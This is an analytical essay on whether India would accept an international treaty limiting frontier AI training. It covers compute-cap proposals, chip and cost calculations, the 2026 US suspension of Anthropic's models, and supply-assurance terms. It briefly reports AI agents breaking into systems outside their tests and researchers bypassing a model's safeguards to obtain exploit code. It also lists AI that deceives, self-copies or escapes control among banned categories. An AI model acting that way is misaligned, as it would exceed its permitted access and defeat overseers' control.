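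The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes India, China, Russia and Brazil, met in New Delhi the same month. Their declaration called for safety, security, international cooperation and access to AI, and promised training in digital skills, according to MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column for the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*. Mithun MK complained that the leaders had recognised the risks without proposing any restraint on frontier development.

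The omission may not mean much. Diplomats usually settle most of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive, and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown were only days old. BRICS also works by consensus, so India would have needed China's agreement to include a limit on frontier models, and Chinese President Xi Jinping used the meeting to propose cooperation on open-source AI.

### "No reason" to pause

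Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The calls followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems outside their tests. Reporters then asked India's IT ministry whether it was also considering a slower pace.

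Unnamed sources in the ministry responded on 21 September that, since India was not at the frontier, "there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They added that "the issue is coming up with frontier models", whereas India had always meant to build applications and models for its own people (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026).

This rules out slowing India's own work but leaves open whether other countries should slow theirs. The officials said India had no reason to pause because it is not at the frontier, which does not apply to the American and Chinese companies that are. India has long made a similar argument about climate change. A treaty that restrained only the leading developers would be compatible with what the ministry said.

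The officials' remarks are compatible with a treaty but do not show support for one. The reporters had asked about India's own pace, so the officials had no reason to give a view on a treaty, and spoken answers from unnamed officials commit the government to very little. The foreign ministry, not the IT ministry, would also lead any treaty negotiations.

The ministry's argument against pausing also holds only while Indian companies remain far from the frontier. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that Sarvam plans a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A cap such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft is well below the frontier, so it could affect Indian developers long before they reached the frontier.

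The sources did not dismiss the safety concerns. They said India's existing requirement to report cyber incidents already covers AI agents that go beyond their assigned tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines for these reports and the rules on what they must contain. India is therefore willing to place legal duties on companies over AI incidents at home, although a duty to report incidents is a much lighter burden than a limit on training.

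### Two ministers and the nuclear comparison

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that India needed a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. In its November 2025 guidelines, the government had preferred to amend existing laws, and a month later the ministry's most senior civil servant had said that no separate AI law was planned. Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within weeks but announced no draft or timetable for the law itself. The process might still end in amendments to current law, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026).

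Vaishnaw also said that any rules had to be "globally aligned", because no country can regulate a borderless technology alone. He pointed to the nuclear industry as an example, in which countries had met and agreed on principles. NDTV's *AI Law In India Soon* (2026) reported that he expected the "top three or top four AI ecosystems in the world", including India, to do the same for AI. The principles would keep models and agents under human control and include "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control".

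This is the closest any minister has come to endorsing a limit, but Vaishnaw was talking about halting a system that misbehaves. A compute cap would go further and prevent developers from training certain systems at all. He did not say who could order a halt or which nuclear rules he had in mind. India takes part in international work on reactor safety, but it spent decades rejecting the non-proliferation rules that other countries had agreed.

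His claim that India belongs among the top three or four seems to conflict with his ministry's statement a month earlier that India is not at the frontier. Both can be true, since a country can have many users and developers of AI without building the most powerful models. Both also suit India, because being behind the frontier spares it from slowing down, and its large AI industry gives it a claim to help write the rules.

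Jaishankar used the nuclear comparison to make almost the opposite point. Opening the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi on 3 December, he said there was now "no Alamogordo moment", referring to the site of the first nuclear test, in 1945. He said the idea that states could close off a technology, control it and use it to "build regimes" was "not what the debate is about anymore", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Warns of Unstable Equilibrium in Global Tech Landscape* (2026). He argued that commercial use and open-source models had made tight control impossible, and gave the example of the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, using AI.

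Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, recalled that India once had to find ways around very strict export restrictions in its dealings with the United States, and described that as a different era, according to a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). He said India's own priority now was to spread AI through its economy (Mohan, in *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*).

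A cap on frontier training assumes that governments can still find and control the few places able to train the largest models. If Jaishankar doubts this, he has a reason to think a treaty would fail, whatever it offered India. But his examples concern the spread of existing models. The Houthis can use a published model without being able to train a frontier one, which still takes a very large number of scarce chips. He was also describing the world as he saw it, and the reports don't show him discussing a treaty proposal. His scepticism probably matters more than Vaishnaw's interest in common principles because his ministry would lead the talks, though Modi would make the final decision.

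India has meanwhile joined arrangements that do treat technology as something to control. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 members that grew out of shared worries about supply chains and China. In November it also joined the United States and other partners in a pact to secure the minerals, chip design and energy that AI needs, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These agreements concern who gets the materials for AI and set no limit on what anyone may build with them. But they suggest that Indian ministers object less to controlled supply when India is among the trusted buyers.

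### Analysts and founders who oppose slowing down in India

Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, said that slowing the adoption of AI in India was "neither feasible nor desirable" (CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*). For most Indian workers, he said, the danger is that AI will spread too little. India imports its most advanced models, so restraint at home would hold back Indian firms and workers without stopping foreign companies from selling to Indian customers. The phrase has come to stand for Indian resistance to a slowdown, but none of these points is an argument against limiting the companies that make those models.

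The industry analyst Achyuta Ghosh made the commercial case. India's IT and outsourcing industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and its foreign clients already expect AI to make the work faster and cheaper. If Indian firms lag behind, those clients may go elsewhere or do the work themselves. According to Ghosh, AI is also reducing the number of graduates the industry hires. Slower frontier development might therefore give Indian workers more time to adjust, though neither he nor Venkatesan is quoted as saying so.

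Company founders have been more directly opposed to waiting. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants India to invest in basic research across many fields without getting locked into the rivalry between the United States and China. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar calls AI a "weapon system" and wants India to speed up so that it can defend itself against rogue actors with ever more capable models. Both have companies that could benefit from more Indian spending on technology, but Pratyush Kumar's argument still matters because the test ban would become the closer precedent if the armed forces adopted it.

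Kumari, who reported these views, added that India could use a period of slower frontier development to expand its computing power and build its own models. India therefore has a selfish reason to welcome a pause by other countries, but the leading countries might refuse a pause that left India free to catch up.

Many Indian researchers doubt the extreme risks of AI. The ethics researcher Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan said that existential risk would "never be central to India's discourse", because the country's problems with AI are practical, such as biased data and misuse of surveillance. Mitesh Khapra, who heads a centre for Indian-language AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said that people "sometimes over-worry" about bias and cultural harm. If ministers share these doubts, they will see a treaty limiting frontier AI as a favour to other countries and expect something in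 return.

### The case for helping to make rules on extreme risks

Those interviews come from *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), which argues instead that Indian policy has dealt with deepfakes, fraud and bias but neglected the dangers of the most advanced models. The three writers, none of whom speaks for the government, published it through the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, a month before the New Delhi summit.

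Their argument starts with national security. India has long suffered from terrorism, and AI could help terrorists make a biological or chemical weapon without smuggling anything across the border. The population is dense and rural health services are limited, so an engineered disease could spread quickly. They also argue that India could do nothing about loss of control once a superintelligent system existed, so prevention is the only remedy. Finally, they fear that India will have no influence over rules its survival could depend on.

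They would class four kinds of AI system as "totally unacceptable" risks: those capable of large-scale cyberattacks; those that help users make chemical or biological weapons; those that deceive people, copy themselves or escape human control; and those that manipulate people on a large scale. They also want India to set strict barriers to such models and require a national security report on every AI system, including imported ones. They say India should support work at the UN to define "red lines", as more than 200 experts had asked in September 2025. Waslekar has separately proposed a cap on compute.

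The same report recommends expanding India's own AI industry, including by at least doubling the country's stock of AI chips from 38,000 by 2028 and setting up a national mission on AI for scientific discovery. Some of the report's aims could conflict. A model good enough to discover new drugs may also be able to help design a toxin, and the report does not explain how India would pursue one capability while prohibiting the other.

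Pankaj Saran, who wrote the foreword, is a former deputy national security adviser and now runs the Delhi think tank NatStrat. He wrote that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. He called it noteworthy that more than 120,000 people had signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but he did not endorse the ban himself. His comments show that at least one person with experience at the top of India's security establishment takes extreme risks seriously, though they are not evidence of what the present National Security Council thinks.

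The government already had some of these worries. Its November 2025 guidelines list loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI. But the New Delhi Declaration, agreed a month after the report appeared, has no red lines. Vaishnaw's remarks in October were closer to what Waslekar and colleagues wanted, although the summer's incidents are a more likely cause than the think-tank report.

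### Calls for a pause that does not preserve the leaders' advantage

MK went further than the Strategic Foresight Group and asked India to seek a pause. He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to their training systems, safety practices and incident reports. Governments would agree in advance on capability levels that trigger more testing or a halt, so they would not have to argue about when artificial general intelligence had arrived.

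MK's main condition is that the pause must not help American and Chinese companies keep their lead. He wrote that without wider access to AI, publicly funded computing and systems in local languages, the pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This is close to Jaswant Singh's complaint about the NPT, though MK does not mention that complaint. The fixed review date would address Singh's objection to the treaty's indefinite extension. MK also faulted Modi's government for never saying publicly that some technical progress may need to slow down.

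Ajay Kumar made a related case in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column for Mahatma Gandhi's birthday that takes its title from his principle of non-violence. He sees two dangers, superintelligence itself and its concentration in the United States and China. He does not ask for a pause, and he doubts that either country would slow down alone. He instead wants India to write rules that become stricter as a model's capabilities grow, much as laboratories take more precautions with more dangerous germs. He also wants it to work with countries aligned with neither on technical verification and common safeguards, then press both to accept them.

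MK's proposal needs Washington and Beijing to agree to inspection before anything happens, whereas India could begin Ajay Kumar's plan by itself. But rules made without those two governments would not bind the companies that worry Kumar most, except perhaps in what they sell to India. MK's condition would also be hard to meet, and he does not say how much computing power or access to models would be enough to stop a pause from freezing the ranking, or who would pay for it.

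## What would a compute limit cost India, and what access could pay for it?

MK did not say how much computing power would make a pause acceptable to India, and the amount depends on how low the limit is. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would not affect Indian developers for years, but the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft would probably prevent them from repeating a training run that an Indian developer has already completed. Access to foreign models also matters. In June 2026 an American order cut India off from two of the most capable models for almost three weeks. Indian officials asked Washington for a supply assurance, much as India had sought one for reactor fuel after the dispute over supplies to its Tarapur plant.

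### Waslekar's "inverse" NPT

Sundeep Waslekar, one of the three writers of the Strategic Foresight Group's report on extreme risks, had proposed his own treaty in mid-2025. In his essay *India's AI Gambit*, which shares its title with the later report, he asked India to rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". It would cap training at 10²⁸ FLOP and inference (running finished models) at 10²¹. Experts would first validate these limits, and auditors would check compliance. The cap would initially last ten years, with five-year reviews.

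He calls his proposed cap an inverse Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT gave privileges to five countries, whereas his cap would restrain only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, that want to pursue artificial general intelligence without restrictions. He set the cap on training compute at 100,000 times what India's language models used at the time. Indian developers would run short of capital, energy, hardware or talent long before they reached it.

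The inference cap is harder to interpret, because Waslekar does not specify whether 10²¹ FLOP applies to a single task, to each second of operation or to a model's lifetime total. He cannot have meant the lifetime total, because a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its capacity would pass 10²¹ FLOP in about a month.

Unlike the NPT, the training cap would require the leaders to sacrifice first, since they would reach it first. But it might not restrict them for some time. Waslekar himself set it well above what GPT-5, then OpenAI's next model, was expected to need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, so the cap could start to restrict the leaders towards the end of the decade.

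A fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years a developer could do with 10²⁸ FLOP what would have taken about 240 times as much at the start. This suits India, which could keep getting better models without larger training runs. But a cap that does not hold India back may also do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence that justifies the treaty. The MIRI draft sets its cap 10,000 times lower and restricts research as well because algorithms keep improving.

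### How far India's chips would go

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of about $1.2 billion for 2024–2029, gives developers subsidised time on chips that private companies supply. Waslekar and colleagues put this shared pool at 38,000 GPUs in October 2025, compared with 850,000 H100-level chips in the United States and 110,000 in China.

Suppose that all 38,000 were H100s capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run used 40 per cent of that capacity, since chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the pool would perform

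38,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 76 days, and one of 10²⁸ takes about 21 years. The pool had grown to more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* in Financial Express. The table repeats this calculation for thresholds from several proposals and laws. The third threshold comes from Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

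| Training run (FLOP) | Origin of the threshold | Time on 38,000 GPUs | Time on 45,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Start of monitoring in the MIRI draft | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Cap in the MIRI draft | 18 hours | 15 hours |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Unconditional ban in Bilge's proposal | 19 days | 16 days |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting rule in President Biden's AI order | 76 days | 64 days |
| 10²⁸ | Waslekar's cap | 21 years | 18 years |

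These times are optimistic for any single run. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that fourteen companies supply the Mission with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google. The pool is therefore not all H100s. The chips also belong to different firms, and joining them into one machine would be hard. However, the count leaves out chips that Indian companies own or rent outside the Mission.

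Indian developers may not be short of chips. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. A pool of 45,000 chips supplies that many hours in less than nine days. The approved hours don't cover all use of the pool, but they are few enough to suggest that a lack of money, data or skilled staff holds many projects back more than a lack of chips does. The suppliers' interest in renting capacity to foreign companies also suggests this.

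Rental prices show how much the level of the cap matters. Waslekar and colleagues put the Mission's price at 65 rupees an hour (about 75 US cents), roughly a quarter of the international rate. At the implied international rate of about $3 an hour, and on the same assumptions about speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, one of 10²⁶ about $210 million and one of 10²⁸ about $21 billion. A start-up could afford the first of these runs, but the last would cost some 17 times the Mission's whole budget. Waslekar was therefore right that Indian developers would run out of money long before they reached his cap.

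### An Indian model already at the strict limit

In 2026 the government unveiled EKA-1, a model for mathematics, coding and reasoning from the Bengaluru company Socket AI. It has 26 billion parameters, and Socket AI trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text, as Financial Express reported. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens and then by six:

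6 × (26 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

About a thousand H100s could do this in five weeks. The estimate assumes that EKA-1 uses every parameter to process every token. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the true figure is lower.

On this estimate, EKA-1 is just over the MIRI cap. India could keep the model if Socket AI had finished it before the agreement took effect, but the company could add only 10²³ FLOP of training, about a twelfth of what it had already used. It could not train a successor of the same size from scratch. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would almost certainly be over the cap too. Even if only 30 billion of its parameters were active for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

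A cap of 10²⁴ would do the most harm to work the government cares about, models for India's own languages and public services. The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 of them for large models that handle more than text. The cap would restrict the larger models just as they became useful. India could reasonably ask for a lot in return for accepting it, but could hardly claim any present loss from Waslekar's cap.

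### The cost of a permanent cap

EKA-1 also shows how quickly the margin below a compute cap can shrink. Waslekar's factor of 100,000 implies that Indian models used about 10²³ FLOP in 2025. EKA-1 used roughly twelve times as much, so his cap is now about 8,500 times the Indian level.

According to Belfield's figures, the compute OpenAI used to train its models grew 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, or about tenfold a year. Indian training runs growing at that rate would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in four years, or in about eight years at threefold a year. The faster pace would take far more money than India now spends, but a treaty can stay in force through several budgets. Waslekar and colleagues estimated that India might find about $20 billion for AI and other emerging technologies over five years from public and private sources, compared with perhaps $350 billion in China and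 $1 trillion in the United States.

A permanent cap would therefore take an option away from India, even if it did India no harm on the day of signing. India refused the NPT in 1968 to protect a similar option. Waslekar's ten-year term reduces this loss, provided that the cap lapses unless India agrees to renew it. He calls for reviews but does not say who could extend the cap afterwards, the way the NPT's members extended their treaty.

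### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* reports that Indian organisations had joined the programme a few days earlier and were testing an older model, Mythos Preview.

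On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both new models by foreign nationals. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged in, it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

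Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also said the Commerce Department's own testers had judged its safeguards very strong.

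The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, nearly nineteen days after the order. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners in the programme, including foreign ones.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for official tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, offering GPT-5.6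 in late June only to a small group of approved customers.

### How India responded

Within two days of the US curbs on Anthropic's models, a senior Indian official said that the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels and that the longer-term damage would be to Anthropic's revenue (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, had just agreed to take 50,000 licences for the models. India is their second-largest market after the United States, with 5.8 per cent of use, according to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*.

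Most of the practical harm was to security work. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity firm Sequretek, told Das and Aryan that losing Fable 5 hardly mattered but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. Neehar Pathare of 63SATS Cybertech said that banks and payment companies had been designing automated tests around such models, and that without them fixing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. Both men sell security services, and the outage was too short to test Pathare's estimate.

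The commentary in *Deccan Herald* likened the order to the denial of technology after India's 1974 nuclear test. The comparison is only partly fair, because the June order was not aimed at India and lasted less than three weeks, whereas American fuel deliveries to Tarapur never resumed. A writer in *Mint* objected that the order drew no distinction between "a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi or a university in Berlin". India's friendship with the United States had not protected it, which is perhaps more worrying for a government that had joined an American technology partnership four months earlier.

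Indian technologists disagreed about the remedy. Zoho's Sridhar Vembu wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open-source models, including Chinese ones, and did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*. Others proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Each year's funding would be more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. The government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

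### What Washington promised

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised India's concern about losing access to American AI technology with Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, in Washington on 24 June. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told reporters afterwards, according to The Tribune's *India seeks assurance from US against abrupt AI technology cutoffs*. He said the Americans had assured India they would not cut off access once they had provided it. He added that India would have to see how this worked in practice, Hindustan Times reported.

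This is the clearest official evidence of what India wants from access to AI. But Krishnan was talking about trade with the United States and did not offer to accept any limit in exchange.

The assurance is weaker than the fuel promises of 2006, which were at least in writing. The public knows of it from the Indian side, while Helberg told reporters only that the two governments would keep talking and that Washington would take a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. The assurance also concerns access that India already has, so Washington could keep it and still hold back each new model. On 30 June Indian government sources said that the United States was working through approvals and wanted some restrictions before wide distribution, according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026).

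Krishnan met Helberg around the time of a Pax Silica summit. India had joined the initiative in February, and officials described it as a pact for economic and military security rather than a trade agreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026). Membership makes India a trusted partner but does not entitle it to any set quantity of chips. Washington has withdrawn the tiered chip export limits it announced in 2025 but could impose new ones.

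Krishnan's answer to dependence was to have at least three or four reliable suppliers of each technology. India managed this with uranium, but it would be harder with advanced chips. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production are each controlled by a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

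India is building part of the computing supply chain at home. It has 40 supercomputers, many with servers designed and made in India, and has developed its own network for linking them, according to Financial Express' *How India is building a supercomputer network to beat foreign supply bottlenecks*. This would soften the effect of a ban on servers or networking equipment. But India still imports its high-end GPUs, and Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, acknowledged to parliament in August that the national pool depends on them.

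### Four kinds of access

Benefit sharing refers to arrangements that give countries without frontier AI developers a share of what AI produces. A treaty could also offer it in return for accepting a limit. The MIRI draft gives little detail on this. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions if that failed.

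Chips would give India the most independence. Developers could use them for any permitted purpose without asking a foreign company, and the hardware would stay in India if relations soured. But exporters would be supplying what the treaty limits, so they would want strict monitoring. Chips are also worth offering only if India is allowed to do something useful with them. Under the MIRI cap, India's present pool could already complete more than 500 maximum-size training runs a year, so India would use extra chips mainly to run models for large numbers of users.

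A shared international laboratory would suit a low cap better, because it could give India a part in work that no country would be allowed to do alone. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal in which only such a body could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Waslekar wants a Global AI Accelerator, modelled on the international fusion project ITER, for research on science, health and climate. He would add regional centres in India, Brazil and South Africa to train people.

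Such a laboratory would take years to build, and the country that hosted it could exclude foreigners as quickly as Washington did in June. In Belfield's version, the United States would lead a partnership of companies and governments for itself and its allies. India is not a treaty ally, so it would have to negotiate to join. If it joined, Indian scientists would help build frontier models, but Indian companies might gain little unless the rules let them use the results.

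Subsidised compute is the most familiar form of access because the IndiaAI Mission already provides it. Foreign money could expand it, much as the ozone fund paid for substitutes for CFCs. Renting another 45,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour would cost about $1.2 billion, as much as the Mission's whole budget and about five times the most the ozone fund had for all developing countries in its first three years. A compute subsidy would also have to continue every year, whereas a factory that has stopped making CFCs needs no further payment.

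Guaranteed use of foreign models would be the cheapest to provide and the quickest to start. Indian companies want it, as the reaction in June showed. It would do the least to help India build models at home, which ministers constantly say they want, and it is the easiest to withdraw. An exporter needs months to cut off a supply of chips, but Anthropic disabled two models worldwide on the day it received the order.

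The best mix of access therefore depends on where the cap is set. If India could still train all the models it wanted, guaranteed access to chips and models would probably matter most. If the cap stopped Indian developers at the level of EKA-1, India would also need a share in the shared laboratory, because otherwise it would always have to buy more capable models from others.

### Chips for certified countries

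Belfield has the most developed plan for using chips as an inducement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether each country's regulation met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, the chip-producing countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified. A country that failed certification could try again after changing its laws.

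He would build this in stages. Producers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where the registry listed them. Later chips would carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Producers would refuse sales to uncertified countries only in the last stage. The rule would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips made, so it would not affect ordinary electronics.

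The plan asks India to regulate its frontier developers. It does not impose a cap, although the producers could add one to the conditions. India might find regulation easier to accept than a cap. Krishnan said in June that it was not yet time to regulate AI, but by October his minister was promising a consultation on a new law. Companies that train nothing near the frontier would have little to report at first.

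Belfield accepts that critics could attack the agreement, like the NPT, as an unfair divide between those who may possess a dangerous capability and those who may not. He expects complaints from large importers without effective regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, a group that would also include India. He replies that export controls already exist and have support from both American parties, so a route to certification would be better than none. That is a good answer for China, which the controls now shut out, but a poor one for India, which has been able to buy tens of thousands of chips without a certificate.

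In the 2008 nuclear deal, suppliers lifted a ban that had hurt India for decades. The main difference with chips is that suppliers would have to impose a ban before they could offer to lift it, and Indians would see this as a threat. The ozone treaty suggests that threats have limited effect, since India did not join, despite the treaty's trade ban, until there was a fund. Belfield's plan would look more like an offer if certified countries received something they cannot get now, such as priority for new chips or a legal guarantee against future quotas.

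### Why a reserve of chips is worth less than a reserve of uranium

Uranium suits a long-term reserve because it keeps for decades and a reactor needs the same kind of fuel throughout that time. Belfield explains that chips are different because each generation improves so much on the last that older ones fall behind within years or even months, so developers must keep buying to stay competitive. A stored chip would still work, but a company using it would pay more for the same result than a rival with newer ones.

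India's existing hardware would stay useful for much longer under a strict treaty that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and slowed the development of better chips, as the MIRI draft would. A stockpile would then protect India quite well, at least until the chips wore out. Under a high cap like Waslekar's, the race would continue and the stockpile would lose value as it does today. India would therefore most need an assured chip supply under the kind of limit that restricts it least.

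Unlike stored uranium, any reserve of chips could become worthless if another party could disable it remotely. One security feature Belfield describes is a small extra processor that slows or stops the chip unless another party regularly renews an electronic certificate. He intends it to deter smuggling, but a government that controlled the certificates could also disable chips that India had already bought.

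India cannot store a model like Fable 5, because it runs on computers the developer controls and customers never receive a copy. India can keep models that developers publish for download, which makes Vembu's advice attractive. But a country that relied on them would have no claim to the best models in a field such as cyber defence, where being second-best can be a serious disadvantage.

### What a supply assurance for AI would contain

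No government has published such a text. The events of June, the fuel clauses of the nuclear deal and the ozone treaty's rule for countries that do not receive promised help suggest what India might ask for:

- access to each new generation of chips and models within a fixed time of their release to American customers;
- notice and written reasons before any restriction, with a short exception for emergencies;
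- restrictions aimed at a particular user or misuse, and not at everyone of a given nationality;
- a backup, such as a second supplier or a copy of the model that a trusted operator runs inside India;
- a ban on disabling chips already delivered, except through a procedure that India has agreed to;
- relief from some of India's own obligations for as long as the access is missing.

The backup would be the hardest of these for Washington to grant. Anyone who stole a copy of a model like Mythos 5 could use it to attack computer systems around the world, and the American government had been unwilling to let foreigners use even the safeguarded version. An operator in India might instead get an older or more restricted model, which would keep a hospital or a tax office running through a short interruption but would not replace the best tools for finding security flaws.

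The nuclear deal left India with the risk of a broken promise, whereas the ozone treaty protected countries still waiting for promised help. An AI treaty could not release India from the compute cap whenever a shipment was late, because one large training run might do the harm the treaty exists to prevent. It could instead suspend India's financial contributions, or let India train somewhat larger models under inspection until supplies resumed.

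Any assurance would also have to allow for real emergencies. If a model turned out to help people build biological weapons, its developer should withdraw it at once, and a promise to India of uninterrupted access would make that harder. A rule of equal treatment could reconcile the two aims. India would accept a sudden withdrawal but could object if American users kept their access. In June Americans lost access along with everyone else, but only because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. American organisations then got Mythos 5 back first. Once companies can verify nationality quickly, Washington will be able to cut off only foreigners, and it will have less reason to hurry to restore their access.

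## What seat in rule-making would India want?

Indian ministers want a part in making AI rules but have not said publicly what seat or voting rule they would accept, so the best evidence of what India would look for is its dealings with two nuclear bodies. India took a seat on the IAEA's first Board of Governors in 1957 and still held one in 2026. It has no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 2008 waiver opened nuclear trade to it, and it has been trying to join since 2016.

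### The IAEA Board

The Board has 35 members and takes many of the agency's main decisions, including whether to approve safeguards agreements. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board gives seats each year to the ten countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the Board also gives a seat to the most advanced country in that region. A conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms, mostly by region. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists India among the 13 countries designated for 2025–26. Pakistan had to win an elected seat. The Statute is a decade older than the NPT and does not mention it, so India's refusal to sign the treaty does not affect its claim.

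India helped shape this rule, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives. Twelve countries, including India, negotiated the draft statute in Washington in 1956. The Indian delegate warned that a few industrialised countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The final text still reserved seats for advanced countries, but it also divided the world into eight regions, much as India had proposed. India took a reserved seat as the most advanced country in South Asia.

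A reserved seat is durable. In June 2026 the European Union condemned Russia's conduct as a designated Board member but acknowledged that the designations followed the Statute's technology test (EEAS, 2026). However, the seat carries no veto. Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so India can be outvoted.

Countries that do not get a seat at the start can wait a long time for one. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Mayhew notes that an amendment adopted in 1984 to make room for China took effect in 1990, and that another, adopted in 1999, is still not in force.

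### Trade without a vote in the NSG

An American draft of the 2008 waiver would have given India some say over the NSG's later rules, through "participation of India in the decisions" on amendments (Outlook India's *The New US Proposal*). In the final text, the members offered only "consultations" (*India NSG Exemption*, 2008). Manmohan Singh accepted this and welcomed the waiver as recognition of India's status as a state with advanced nuclear technology (Outlook India's *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*).

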